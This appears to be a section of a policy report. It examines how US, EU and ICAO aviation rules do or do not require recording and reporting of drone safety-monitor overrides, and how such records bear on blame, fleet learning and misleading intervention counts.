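### What US drone operators report today

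Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations. Section 107.9, which Rupprecht Law reproduces with the FAA's explanation, requires the remote pilot to report an accident that causes a serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. If a monitor cuts the power and a $20,000 drone smashes into an empty field, nobody has to report it, but the pilot must file a report if the same drone lands gently on a parked car and does $600 of damage to the paint. Part 107 has no general requirement to keep a flight log, though the FAA can attach conditions when it grants a waiver.

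The NTSB used to count damage to an uncrewed aircraft as an accident only if the aircraft weighed at least 300 pounds (136 kg). Without that threshold, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), it would have had to investigate numerous small crashes "with no significant safety issues". In 2022 it replaced the weight threshold with a different test. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Report User Guide* (2021), an accident now involves a death, a serious injury, or substantial damage to an aircraft that holds an airworthiness certificate. Operators must also tell the NTSB immediately about a true flyaway, in which a flight-control failure leaves the pilot unable to control the aircraft.

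Two FAA forms come much closer than the accident rules to recording interventions. The first is a monthly summary for companies that fly under exemptions, waivers and similar approvals. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Monthly Flight Reports User Guide* has operators count every "Land Now" event (an immediate landing to leave the airspace). For each one, they state whether the drone landed automatically or on command, what caused the landing and what they did to prevent another. They also list each encounter within 6,000 feet horizontally and 500 feet vertically of a crewed aircraft, with the number of automatic avoidance manoeuvres. A version for companies with exemptions adds every loss of communication longer than six seconds, the time a drone flying at 15 m/s takes to cover 90 m.

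The monthly form also has a column for flights with "interventions", which the FAA defines as unplanned events "with a potential impact on pilot workload beyond normal operating procedures". In all of the FAA's examples, such as a hold or a return to base, the pilot rather than the aircraft starts the action. An override that the remote pilot never notices doesn't add to the pilot's workload, so a company could leave such overrides out of the count and still follow the definition.

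The second form, the anomaly report, fits the helipad case better. An anomaly is an event that adversely affects the flight but is not an accident or incident. It must also either trigger a technical or procedural mitigation or take the aircraft outside its operational boundaries. The listed types include a geofence crossing, a lost link that lasts long enough to trigger a response, and a parachute that opens unexpectedly. The last category covers any other anomaly that triggered a mitigation. The faulty turn near the helipad probably belongs there, although a company could argue that a few seconds of braking did not adversely affect the flight.

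For a geofence crossing, operators state whether the automatic system responded, what it did and how long the drone stayed outside the boundary. The form has no equivalent questions for a drone that stopped just inside, so the FAA learns more about crossings the system failed to prevent than about those it narrowly prevented. The form also has no dedicated fields for the original command, the software version or what the pilot's screen showed.

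The FAA promises not to use anomaly reports to punish anyone, and operators may instead send the information to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. This should encourage honest reports, which help in learning about trends, but it also makes the form a poor basis for holding one company to account.

### What the proposed Part 108 would add

Part 108 would let companies routinely fly drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg) beyond the operator's sight, at or below 400 feet. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and had 16 months to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the deadline passed on 7 December and that the next morning the rule was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations. It had been there since 10 July. The final text could differ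 from the proposal on any of the points below.

Under the proposal, companies would have to keep a record of every flight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, each record would include the date, time and duration, registration number, purpose, flight path with altitudes, staff assigned, and landing locations. Companies would also have to record mechanical problems, maintenance and training. For the helipad flight, these records would show which drone flew, roughly where it went and who was on duty, but not that the navigation software commanded the turn, that the monitor blocked it, or that the remote pilot got an alert.

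Some of the missing information would exist elsewhere. Manufacturers would keep documents on their aircraft's configuration, and companies that supply data services, such as those that keep drones apart, would keep records of software revisions. An engineer could combine these with the flight record to work out which software the drone was running. But the fault in this case was in the route map, and if the delivery company drew that map itself, neither set of records would have to include it.

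The list of events to report to the FAA is longer than under Part 107:

- landings that the company did not plan or that the drone makes as a precaution
- losing control of the drone or contact with it
- malfunctions that lead to a drone flying where it has no permission to be
- outages of an automated data service
- security breaches through which the company loses control of a drone, and break-ins to its premises, networks or data
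- property damage of more than $500

Companies would therefore have to report some interventions even when there was no accident. Wing's landing on the Queensland power line would have qualified as a precautionary landing even if the power had stayed on. A lost link would also qualify, and the fact sheet gives no minimum duration. If the final rule has none, companies may report every brief dropout, and useful reports could be hard to find among them. The six seconds on the monthly form would be an obvious minimum to use.

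The third item matters most for geofences. It makes a malfunction reportable if it *leads to* a flight into an unauthorised area. If a faulty map makes a drone command a wrong turn, the malfunction is reportable when the drone's monitor fails and it crosses the boundary, but not when the drone stops in time. The second case also reveals the faulty map, and the FAA could have warned other companies about it.

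| Event | Part 107 accident report | Monthly form | Anomaly form | Proposed Part 108 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocks a turn and the mission resumes | No | Only if it could affect the pilot's workload | Arguably | Not on the list |
| Pilot takes over after repeated overrides | No | Yes, as an intervention | Arguably | Only if control was lost |
| Link fails for eight seconds and recovers | No | Yes, for companies with exemptions | Only if the drone responded | Yes, on the wording of the fact sheet |
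| Drone lands by itself in a car park, no damage | No | Yes, as "Land Now" | Yes | Yes |

Under the proposal, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, while flight coordinators would "directly oversee" the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, describes this as moving responsibility for safety from the individual remote pilot to the company. She also notes that a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than the person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The emergency requirement is harder to meet because several drones may need help at once.

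Industry groups objected that coordinators would only give high-level commands through automated systems and could not fly a drone directly, according to DLA Piper (2025). This limit would make the coordinator's part of the intervention record easier to keep. Flying with a control stick produces a continuous stream of small movements, whereas a coordinator who can order only a hold, a return or a landing produces a short list of commands that the ground station can store in full.

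Part 108 could also unintentionally narrow the NTSB's role. Its drones would not need traditional airworthiness certificates, because the FAA would accept their design on the basis of industry standards. But the NTSB's definition of an accident counts damage only to aircraft that hold a certificate. Unless one of the two definitions changes, a 599 kg drone could be destroyed after a mistaken intervention without the event counting as an "unmanned aircraft accident", as long as nobody was killed or seriously hurt. The operator might still have to report it to the FAA, but that report would not replace an independent investigation.

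### European occurrence reporting

European law already treats some automatic interventions as reportable. The EU's list of reportable occurrences in Implementing Regulation 2015/1018 includes the activation of flight-envelope protection on crewed aircraft, regardless of whether anyone was hurt or the protection was right to act. An event like the Lufthansa A321's loss of height near Bilbao would belong on the list even if the crew had recovered within seconds.

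The duty is much weaker for many drones. Regulation 376/2014, the main law on occurrence reporting, excludes drones that need no certificate or declaration, unless the event kills or seriously injures someone or involves a crewed aircraft. Countries may apply it more widely. If the helipad drone falls under this exclusion, the company has to report the override only if, for example, it involved an air ambulance.

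Where the regulation does apply, the person has 72 hours from learning of the event to report it to the company, and the company then has 72 hours to inform the authority. Up to six days can pass before anyone outside the company knows. By then, the PX4 drone that flew six hours a day would have filled its memory card and begun deleting its oldest logs. A company therefore has to secure the data when it first learns of the event, without waiting for the authority to ask.

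A separate duty to keep records may be more useful in the helipad case. Delivery flights beyond the pilot's sight normally fall into the EU's "specific" category, between low-risk flights that need no permission and those that need full certification. Implementing Regulation 2019/947 requires operators in this category to keep information on their operations for at least three years, including "any unusual technical or operational occurrences". The first override at the helipad is surely unusual. It is less clear whether an override still counts as unusual after the drones have stopped at the same geofence every day for a month, because the company might then regard it as routine. The duty also depends on the company noticing the event, so it does not help with an override that the drone never logged.

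### How the EU AI Act affects aircraft

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging rule of any law discussed here. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

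Neither article applies directly to a drone's navigation software. The Act divides regulated products into two groups. For the first, which includes lifts and medical devices, its high-risk requirements apply as they stand. Civil aircraft are in the second group, where existing safety law takes priority. For these, Article 108 of the Act (unrelated to the US Part 108) amends Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law. When the Commission writes detailed aviation rules about AI that serves as a safety component, it has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The route from Article 12 to the helipad drone therefore has three steps:

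1. The AI Act sets the general requirement for automatic logs.
2. The amended aviation law obliges the Commission to consider that requirement.
3. A detailed aviation rule tells the manufacturer or operator what to record.

Only the third step would create a duty that an inspector could enforce, and "take into account" leaves the Commission free to adapt the requirement. The amendment refers to the part of the Act that contains Articles 8 to 15, but the duty on providers and users to keep the logs for at least six months is in Articles 19 and 26, which the amendment does not mention. Unless the drafters add a retention period, aviation law could therefore require systems to be able to log without requiring anyone to keep the logs for a set time.

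Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. The date matters less for aircraft, because the practical duties depend on when the detailed aviation rules arrive.

EASA began that work in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI. It sets out general specifications, which a later step is meant to build into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's guidance from March 2024, which is not binding by itself, indicates what a recording rule could look like. It calls for systems that can record the operational data needed to explain their behaviour after a flight, including their interactions with the user. Such a rule would cover the original command and the pilot's response, which most existing recorders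 miss.

Under the delegated oversight in the June 2026 draft of EASA's concept paper, investigators would have no supervisor to ask what happened. The record would therefore have to cover both the AI and the system monitoring it, including the times the monitoring system determined that no action was necessary.

A conventional geofence monitor might fall outside all of these AI rules, because it contains no machine learning. If the rules require logs only from the learned navigation software, the drone would have to record the turn that software commanded but not the braking that replaced it. A sensible rule would cover every step from the first command to the motors, whether or not that step uses AI.

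### International standards and ASTM F3269

ICAO's standards bind countries, which then write them into national law. Annex 13, on accident investigation, covers harmless events as "serious incidents" if an accident was highly probable, so a drone that nearly hits a helicopter could qualify. But countries are required to investigate a serious incident only if the aircraft's maximum mass is above 2,250 kg, and the heaviest drone that Part 108 would allow is about a quarter of that. Investigators may still investigate smaller aircraft if they expect to learn something, as Australia's did with the light-show drones.

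Annex 6, which covers flight recorders, is also aimed at large aircraft. It requires a flight data recorder to keep at least the last 25 hours of operation. That is ample after a crash, when the recorder stops, but not for a complaint about an aircraft that has kept flying. A drone that flew six hours a day and kept only the minimum would overwrite the helipad event on the fifth day, before the hospital complained. ICAO has written a new Part IV of the annex for remotely piloted aircraft, applicable from 26 November 2026, but it covers only international flights and so excludes a parcel drone crossing one town.

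ASTM F3269, the standard for run-time assurance, is voluntary. Following it does not legally oblige a company to keep records or send them to an authority. This could change if the FAA accepted the standard as a way to show that a Part 108 drone is airworthy, since parts of it would then in effect become conditions for flying. Recording would fit easily into the design, as Auto GCAS already records each event.

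### Which interventions fall outside the rules

The rules look stronger or weaker depending on the duty. Here, notifying means telling the supervising person during the flight.

| Duty | US today | Proposed Part 108 | European Union | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | No general flight log under Part 107 | Each flight's path, times and staff; overrides not listed | Unusual occurrences in the specific category; AI logging to be taken into account | Recorders, mainly on large aircraft |
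| Keep | No general duty under Part 107 | Flight and maintenance records | At least three years in the specific category | At least the last 25 hours on a flight data recorder |
| Notify the supervisor | No general duty to announce an override | Coordinator must oversee; override alerts not listed | Human oversight of AI to be taken into account | No general duty to announce an override |
| Report to the authority | Injury or damage; some automatic landings and avoidance manoeuvres on FAA forms | Unplanned landings, lost control or communication, flights into unauthorised areas | Significant risks; for many drones only injuries or events with crewed aircraft | Accidents; serious incidents mainly above 2,250 kg |

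The third row is the weakest because a regulator can hold a person responsible for supervising a drone without requiring the drone to notify that person when it overrides a command. The other rows most clearly miss successful overrides, in which the monitor blocks a dangerous command, the drone stays within its limits and the mission resumes. They also miss a safety filter's small corrections and hovers that end before a landing is needed. These interventions reveal a faulty map or a badly trained controller while it is still easy to fix.

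Requiring a separate report for each intervention would be a poor remedy. If 1,000 drones each made 20 small corrections an hour and flew six hours a day, the authority would receive 120,000 reports daily. The FAA's monthly form has a better model, because operators enter the number of automatic avoidance manoeuvres for each encounter. A similar count of overrides, sorted by rule and place, would take one line per geofence. If the company also had to keep the underlying records for a few months, an inspector who saw 400 overrides at one helipad could ask for the details.

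## How records support accountability, and where they fall short

An inspector who finds 400 overrides at one helipad can ask for details. The hospital is more likely to ask who was at fault, and the remote pilot on duty is the easiest person to blame. Whether blaming the pilot is fair depends largely on what the intervention records contain.

### Testing whether a person can answer for a flight

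*Meaningful human command* (2023), a paper on autonomous weapons, lists three usual conditions for moral responsibility: control over one's own decisions, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act. A remote pilot may meet or fail these conditions within seconds, and memory is poor evidence of whether the pilot met them. This is the main argument for recording every intervention, because nobody can fairly hold the pilot to account without showing what the pilot knew and could do, and what the aircraft did.

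In the sample record from the helipad, the drone stopped about four seconds after the monitor took control. The pilot took 12 seconds to acknowledge the alert, which is typical of the drone pilots NASA measured. By then the drone had been still for about eight seconds. The pilot could not have prevented the approach, so it would be unfair to blame the pilot for it.

By the tenth override at the same geofence that day, the pilot would have seen nine alerts and had hours to act on them. The record would then count against the pilot as clearly as it cleared them before, but only if they were allowed to suspend the route. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes authority and skill among the things a person needs in order to intervene. To assess whether the pilot had both, investigators need the company's procedures and training files as well as the flight data. After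 the Autoland landing in Colorado, The Air Current could not establish whether any operator formally trained pilots to work with the system.

Knowledge is the hardest condition to prove. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the information was available, whether the person noticed it and whether they interpreted it correctly. A ground-station log mainly shows whether the information was available. The Lion Air crew noticed their trim wheels turning but did not know about MCAS, so they would have failed only on interpretation.

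*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises work by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who distinguish several kinds of responsibility gap. A good record helps when nobody can be blamed or nobody can explain why something happened. Another kind of gap arises when nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. A record cannot fix that, so the company has to give someone the alerts, time and authority to act.

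### Who should answer

Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot that will fly a Cessna Caravan, a small cargo and passenger aeroplane, from taxiing to landing. The company expects a remote pilot to be accountable for the flight once nobody is on board. Its vice president Brandon Suarez told The Air Current that aviation already works this way "and we don't want to change it". The arrangement makes clear who has the final say in an emergency. Suarez also asks what information and capability a person needs before anyone can hold them accountable. An intervention record can show whether the company gave the pilot both.

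Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aircraft certification, argues that software can perform a task, but only a person or an organisation made up of people can answer for it. The safety monitor braked the drone near the helipad, but people at the delivery company answer for the faulty map and people at the manufacturer answer for the trigger distance. Eding Yi, writing for the World Economic Forum, wants accountability to cover this whole chain of decisions, including the regulator's. Everyone in a long chain can blame someone else, but recording the source of each command and the version of each file makes that harder.

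*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human tends to absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning therefore started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. All 228 people aboard died. The flight recorders captured the sequence, and the French investigators' report covered the aircraft's confusing feedback as well as the crew's mistakes. American news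 outlets still focused on the pilots, which shows that a complete record does not guarantee a fair reading.

The order in which evidence comes out also matters. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Within days, the public could watch a video of the safety driver looking down, and the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, the NTSB reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking, which might have prevented the collision, was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. A drone company could similarly make a pilot seem at fault by publishing a record of the pilot's slow response without the monitor's data.

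Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

These cases illustrate the idea but cannot show how often people are blamed unfairly, and a person in a crumple zone may also have made a real mistake. The safety driver in Tempe, for example, may have been watching a television show. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests that the nearest person is still so easily blamed because they are the easiest to sue and their failure to step in is the most visible part of the event. In The Air Current's view, the Colorado pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if Autoland had failed, whether or not they had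 the information to supervise it.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams, points out that some operators understand what is happening but have no real power over it, while others lack the information to understand it. Records can show which problem an operator had, and the remedies differ. Better alerts would help only the operators who lacked information.

### The YFQ-42A crash

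On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from its maker's airport in California. General Atomics is developing the uncrewed jet for the US Air Force to fly alongside crewed fighters. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and test flights resumed in May.

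An autopilot with the wrong figure for an aircraft's centre of gravity may move the control surfaces too much or too little, because the centre of gravity affects how strongly the aircraft responds to them. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, later said the fault was in a new autopilot designed for fighter-style manoeuvres. According to *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), that autopilot had flown only about 43 times, compared with almost 700,000 flights for the company's standard autopilot.

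Neither account mentions a safety monitor stepping in or a remote pilot trying to take over, so we can't assume that either happened. The accounts also don't establish whether the software miscalculated from correct data or started from a wrong figure. This matters for accountability because a miscalculation points to the software's developers, while a wrong input might point to whoever prepared the aircraft for flight.

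The maker and its customer hold the evidence that could answer these questions. They investigated the crash jointly, and an Air Force colonel quoted in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* said they had "learned from the data". Both wanted the programme to continue, with a production decision due by the end of September. Outsiders cannot check their explanation, though it may well be right.

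The Air Force has been more open about the crash of a crewed jet, a T-38C trainer, in Alabama on 12 May. It released an accident board's findings on 30 October. *T-38C Lost Both Horizontal Stabilizers Before Crashing in Alabama, Investigation Finds* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that maintenance errors had allowed a pin to work loose. The Air Force does not appear to have published a comparable report on the YFQ-42A. The programme has meanwhile moved on to weapons tests, including a missile launch from the aircraft's internal bay, reported on 2 December in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026).

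### Learning from a fleet's records

Most interventions will never lead to a dispute over blame. Their records are mainly useful to engineers, who look at weeks of events and change the system, while a remote pilot deals with one event as it happens. Gaube and colleagues call the engineers' work systemic oversight.

The simplest method is to look for trends. An engineer can divide overrides by flight hours and compare the rates by place, weather and software version. If the rate rises from 2 to 6 per 100 hours after a navigation update, and the routes and monitor settings have stayed the same, the update is the most likely cause.

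A near-miss review starts with the smallest safety margins, since one drone that stopped half a metre from a geofence deserves more attention than 50 that stopped 10 m away. The reviewer then asks what would have happened without the override. Waymo has done this for its driverless cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles and lists both actual collisions and cases in which a trained operator took over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have hit something. The same method could separate necessary overrides from nuisance interventions on drones. But a company that simulates its own near misses has an interest in the result, so it should keep the inputs for someone else to check.

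Records can also justify retuning a monitor. If drones stopped at least 12 m from the geofence in each of 500 overrides, the company might let the monitor act a few metres later. But event records leave out the hazards the monitor missed, so an engineer who relies on them alone will keep finding reasons to loosen the monitor.

Every software change also weakens the evidence of safety from older records. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, points out that safety statistics from past driving no longer hold once the code changes. General Atomics' 700,000 earlier flights were similarly weak evidence that the YFQ-42A's new autopilot was safe.

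### Why intervention counts mislead

If a company summarises these records as one number, such as interventions per 1,000 flights, that number will depend heavily on the monitor's settings. Suppose that in one month 30 drones heading towards a geofence come within 40 m of it, and 90 come within 50 m. Moving the trigger from 40 m to 50 m would triple the number of overrides, although the navigation software would be no more dangerous than before. A company whose reputation depended on a low count would have a reason to shorten the trigger distance.

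California used a count like this for driverless cars for more than a decade. From 2014, companies had to report disengagements, in which a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, cited these reports when it criticised Uber's robotaxi plans. It noted that Nuro, one of Uber's partners, averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have become worse, but the company may also have tested on harder roads or told its drivers to take over sooner.

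California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The state's definition of a disengagement was also unclear. Waymo's 2020 paper described it as covering only certain safety-relevant disengagements, but the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

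*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier study that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. Some of the other 177 may also have been dangerous, because the driver may have prevented an accident by taking over. The paper also cites another study, which found that many reports contained too little information to reconstruct what had happened.

California has dropped the count because, in the DMV's words, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The replacement rules, announced in April in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The version described in February defined hard braking as a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second that slows the car by 3 m/s or more, on roads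 with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. A company can't change the number of these events as easily by giving its drivers new instructions. The reports still need interpretation, because hard braking may be the right response to a child in the road.

Another approach is to grade each intervention by the harm it prevented. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) presents a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale for test flights of aircraft with AI systems:

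| Harm the pilot avoided | Score with an existing procedure | Score with an improvised procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience only | 1 | 2 |
| Minor damage or injury | 3 | 4 |
| Major aircraft damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

Evaluators must also check whether each intervention was appropriate, since a pilot who takes over needlessly can make a flight more dangerous. In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk to fellow flight testers, former FAA test pilot Buck Joslin presents a scale for rating interventions. He devised it partly because existing reporting systems concentrate on pilots' errors and have no standard way to record what pilots do well. He tried it on voluntary reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A keyword search found 139 reports, though some proved irrelevant when read. The scores ranged from 1 to 5, and normal and emergency conditions were about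 equally common.

The scale is more informative than a count, but to score an intervention, someone has to judge what would have happened without it. Keeping a drone away from a helipad might save lives if a helicopter is landing there, but might avoid only an inconvenience if the helipad is empty. Joslin also gives a high score to any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing, even if the correction was small. Flights with many landings could therefore look worse.

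A count of zero can be misleading too. If a monitor completes 1,000 flights without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from this equation:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05

After 1,000 flights without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%, or one failure in 334 flights. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 flights a day would have about 30 failures daily. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* what 95% confidence means here. If the true rate were above 0.3%, the chance of seeing 1,000 flights without a failure would be less than 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%.

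If no flight has had a failure, dividing 3 by the number of flights gives a rough upper limit on the plausible failure rate. Even if all 43 flights of a new autopilot had gone well, a failure rate of about 7% would still be plausible. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million flights without a failure, all with the same software and in similar conditions.

Zhao and colleagues propose combining test results with earlier evidence, such as the verification of a simple safety monitor, which can reduce the testing needed. They warn against basing safety claims on a falling trend in disengagements. Disengagement logs contain spurious events and omit dangerous situations that nobody noticed.

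### Objections to recording every intervention

Remote pilots may dislike a system that stores every alert they receive and how quickly they respond, and with good reason. An employer that ranked pilots by response time would teach them to silence alarms without reading them. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can undermine oversight in this way. The employer can limit the record to what the screen displayed and which commands the pilot gave, leaving out the pilot's face and conversations. It can also allow access to individual response times only after a serious event. The pilot should be able to see the whole record, because otherwise the employer could present only the parts that help its case.

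Self-incrimination is a harder problem. Under ICAO's Annex 13, accident investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. This makes people more likely to speak openly, but anyone trying to establish accountability will want the same evidence. A sensible compromise would be to let courts and regulators use the automatic record but protect what people tell safety investigators, except in cases of deliberate harm or gross negligence. The drone's data exist whether or not the pilot cooperates, but the pilot may never say why they ignored the third alert if the answer could get them fired. Protected reports can still be inaccurate, and Joslin notes that nobody verifies those sent to NASA's system.

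Secrecy already limits research. Flight-test reports are often proprietary, so Joslin used the NASA reports. Manufacturers may argue that detailed records would reveal trade secrets, but explaining the helipad override requires only the command, the rule that blocked it, the measurements and the software versions. None of these shows how a learned controller works inside. The California DMV's approach could also suit drones. The DMV asks companies to describe how their evidence supports their safety case, without submitting all of it, and can demand specific information after an incident.

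There is also too much data for anyone to read. At PX4's default logging rate, 1,000 drones each flying six hours a day would produce about 1 TB daily. Software can sort the events, and people can read those with the smallest margins and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a position error could make a close call look safe. If 5% of records contain such an error, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reviewer would still need independent data to recognise it.

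Good records can also make poor human control look adequate. A log full of alerts and acknowledgements seems to prove that a human was in charge, even if that person never had time to act. Gaube and colleagues describe this as an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. Certification can add to the problem because, as Elish notes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets the specified time to take over, which makes any later failure look like the pilot's.

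But the same log can show that the pilot's role is unworkable, if someone compares the time pilots had with the time they needed. At the helipad, the pilot had less than four seconds before the drone stopped by itself, but took 12 seconds to respond. If most alerts are like this, the company should stop counting the pilot as a safeguard against crossing the geofence and leave them only decisions that allow more time, such as when to suspend a route. The company and the manufacturer would then be responsible for the braking, and the pilot for leaving the route open after the ninth alert.
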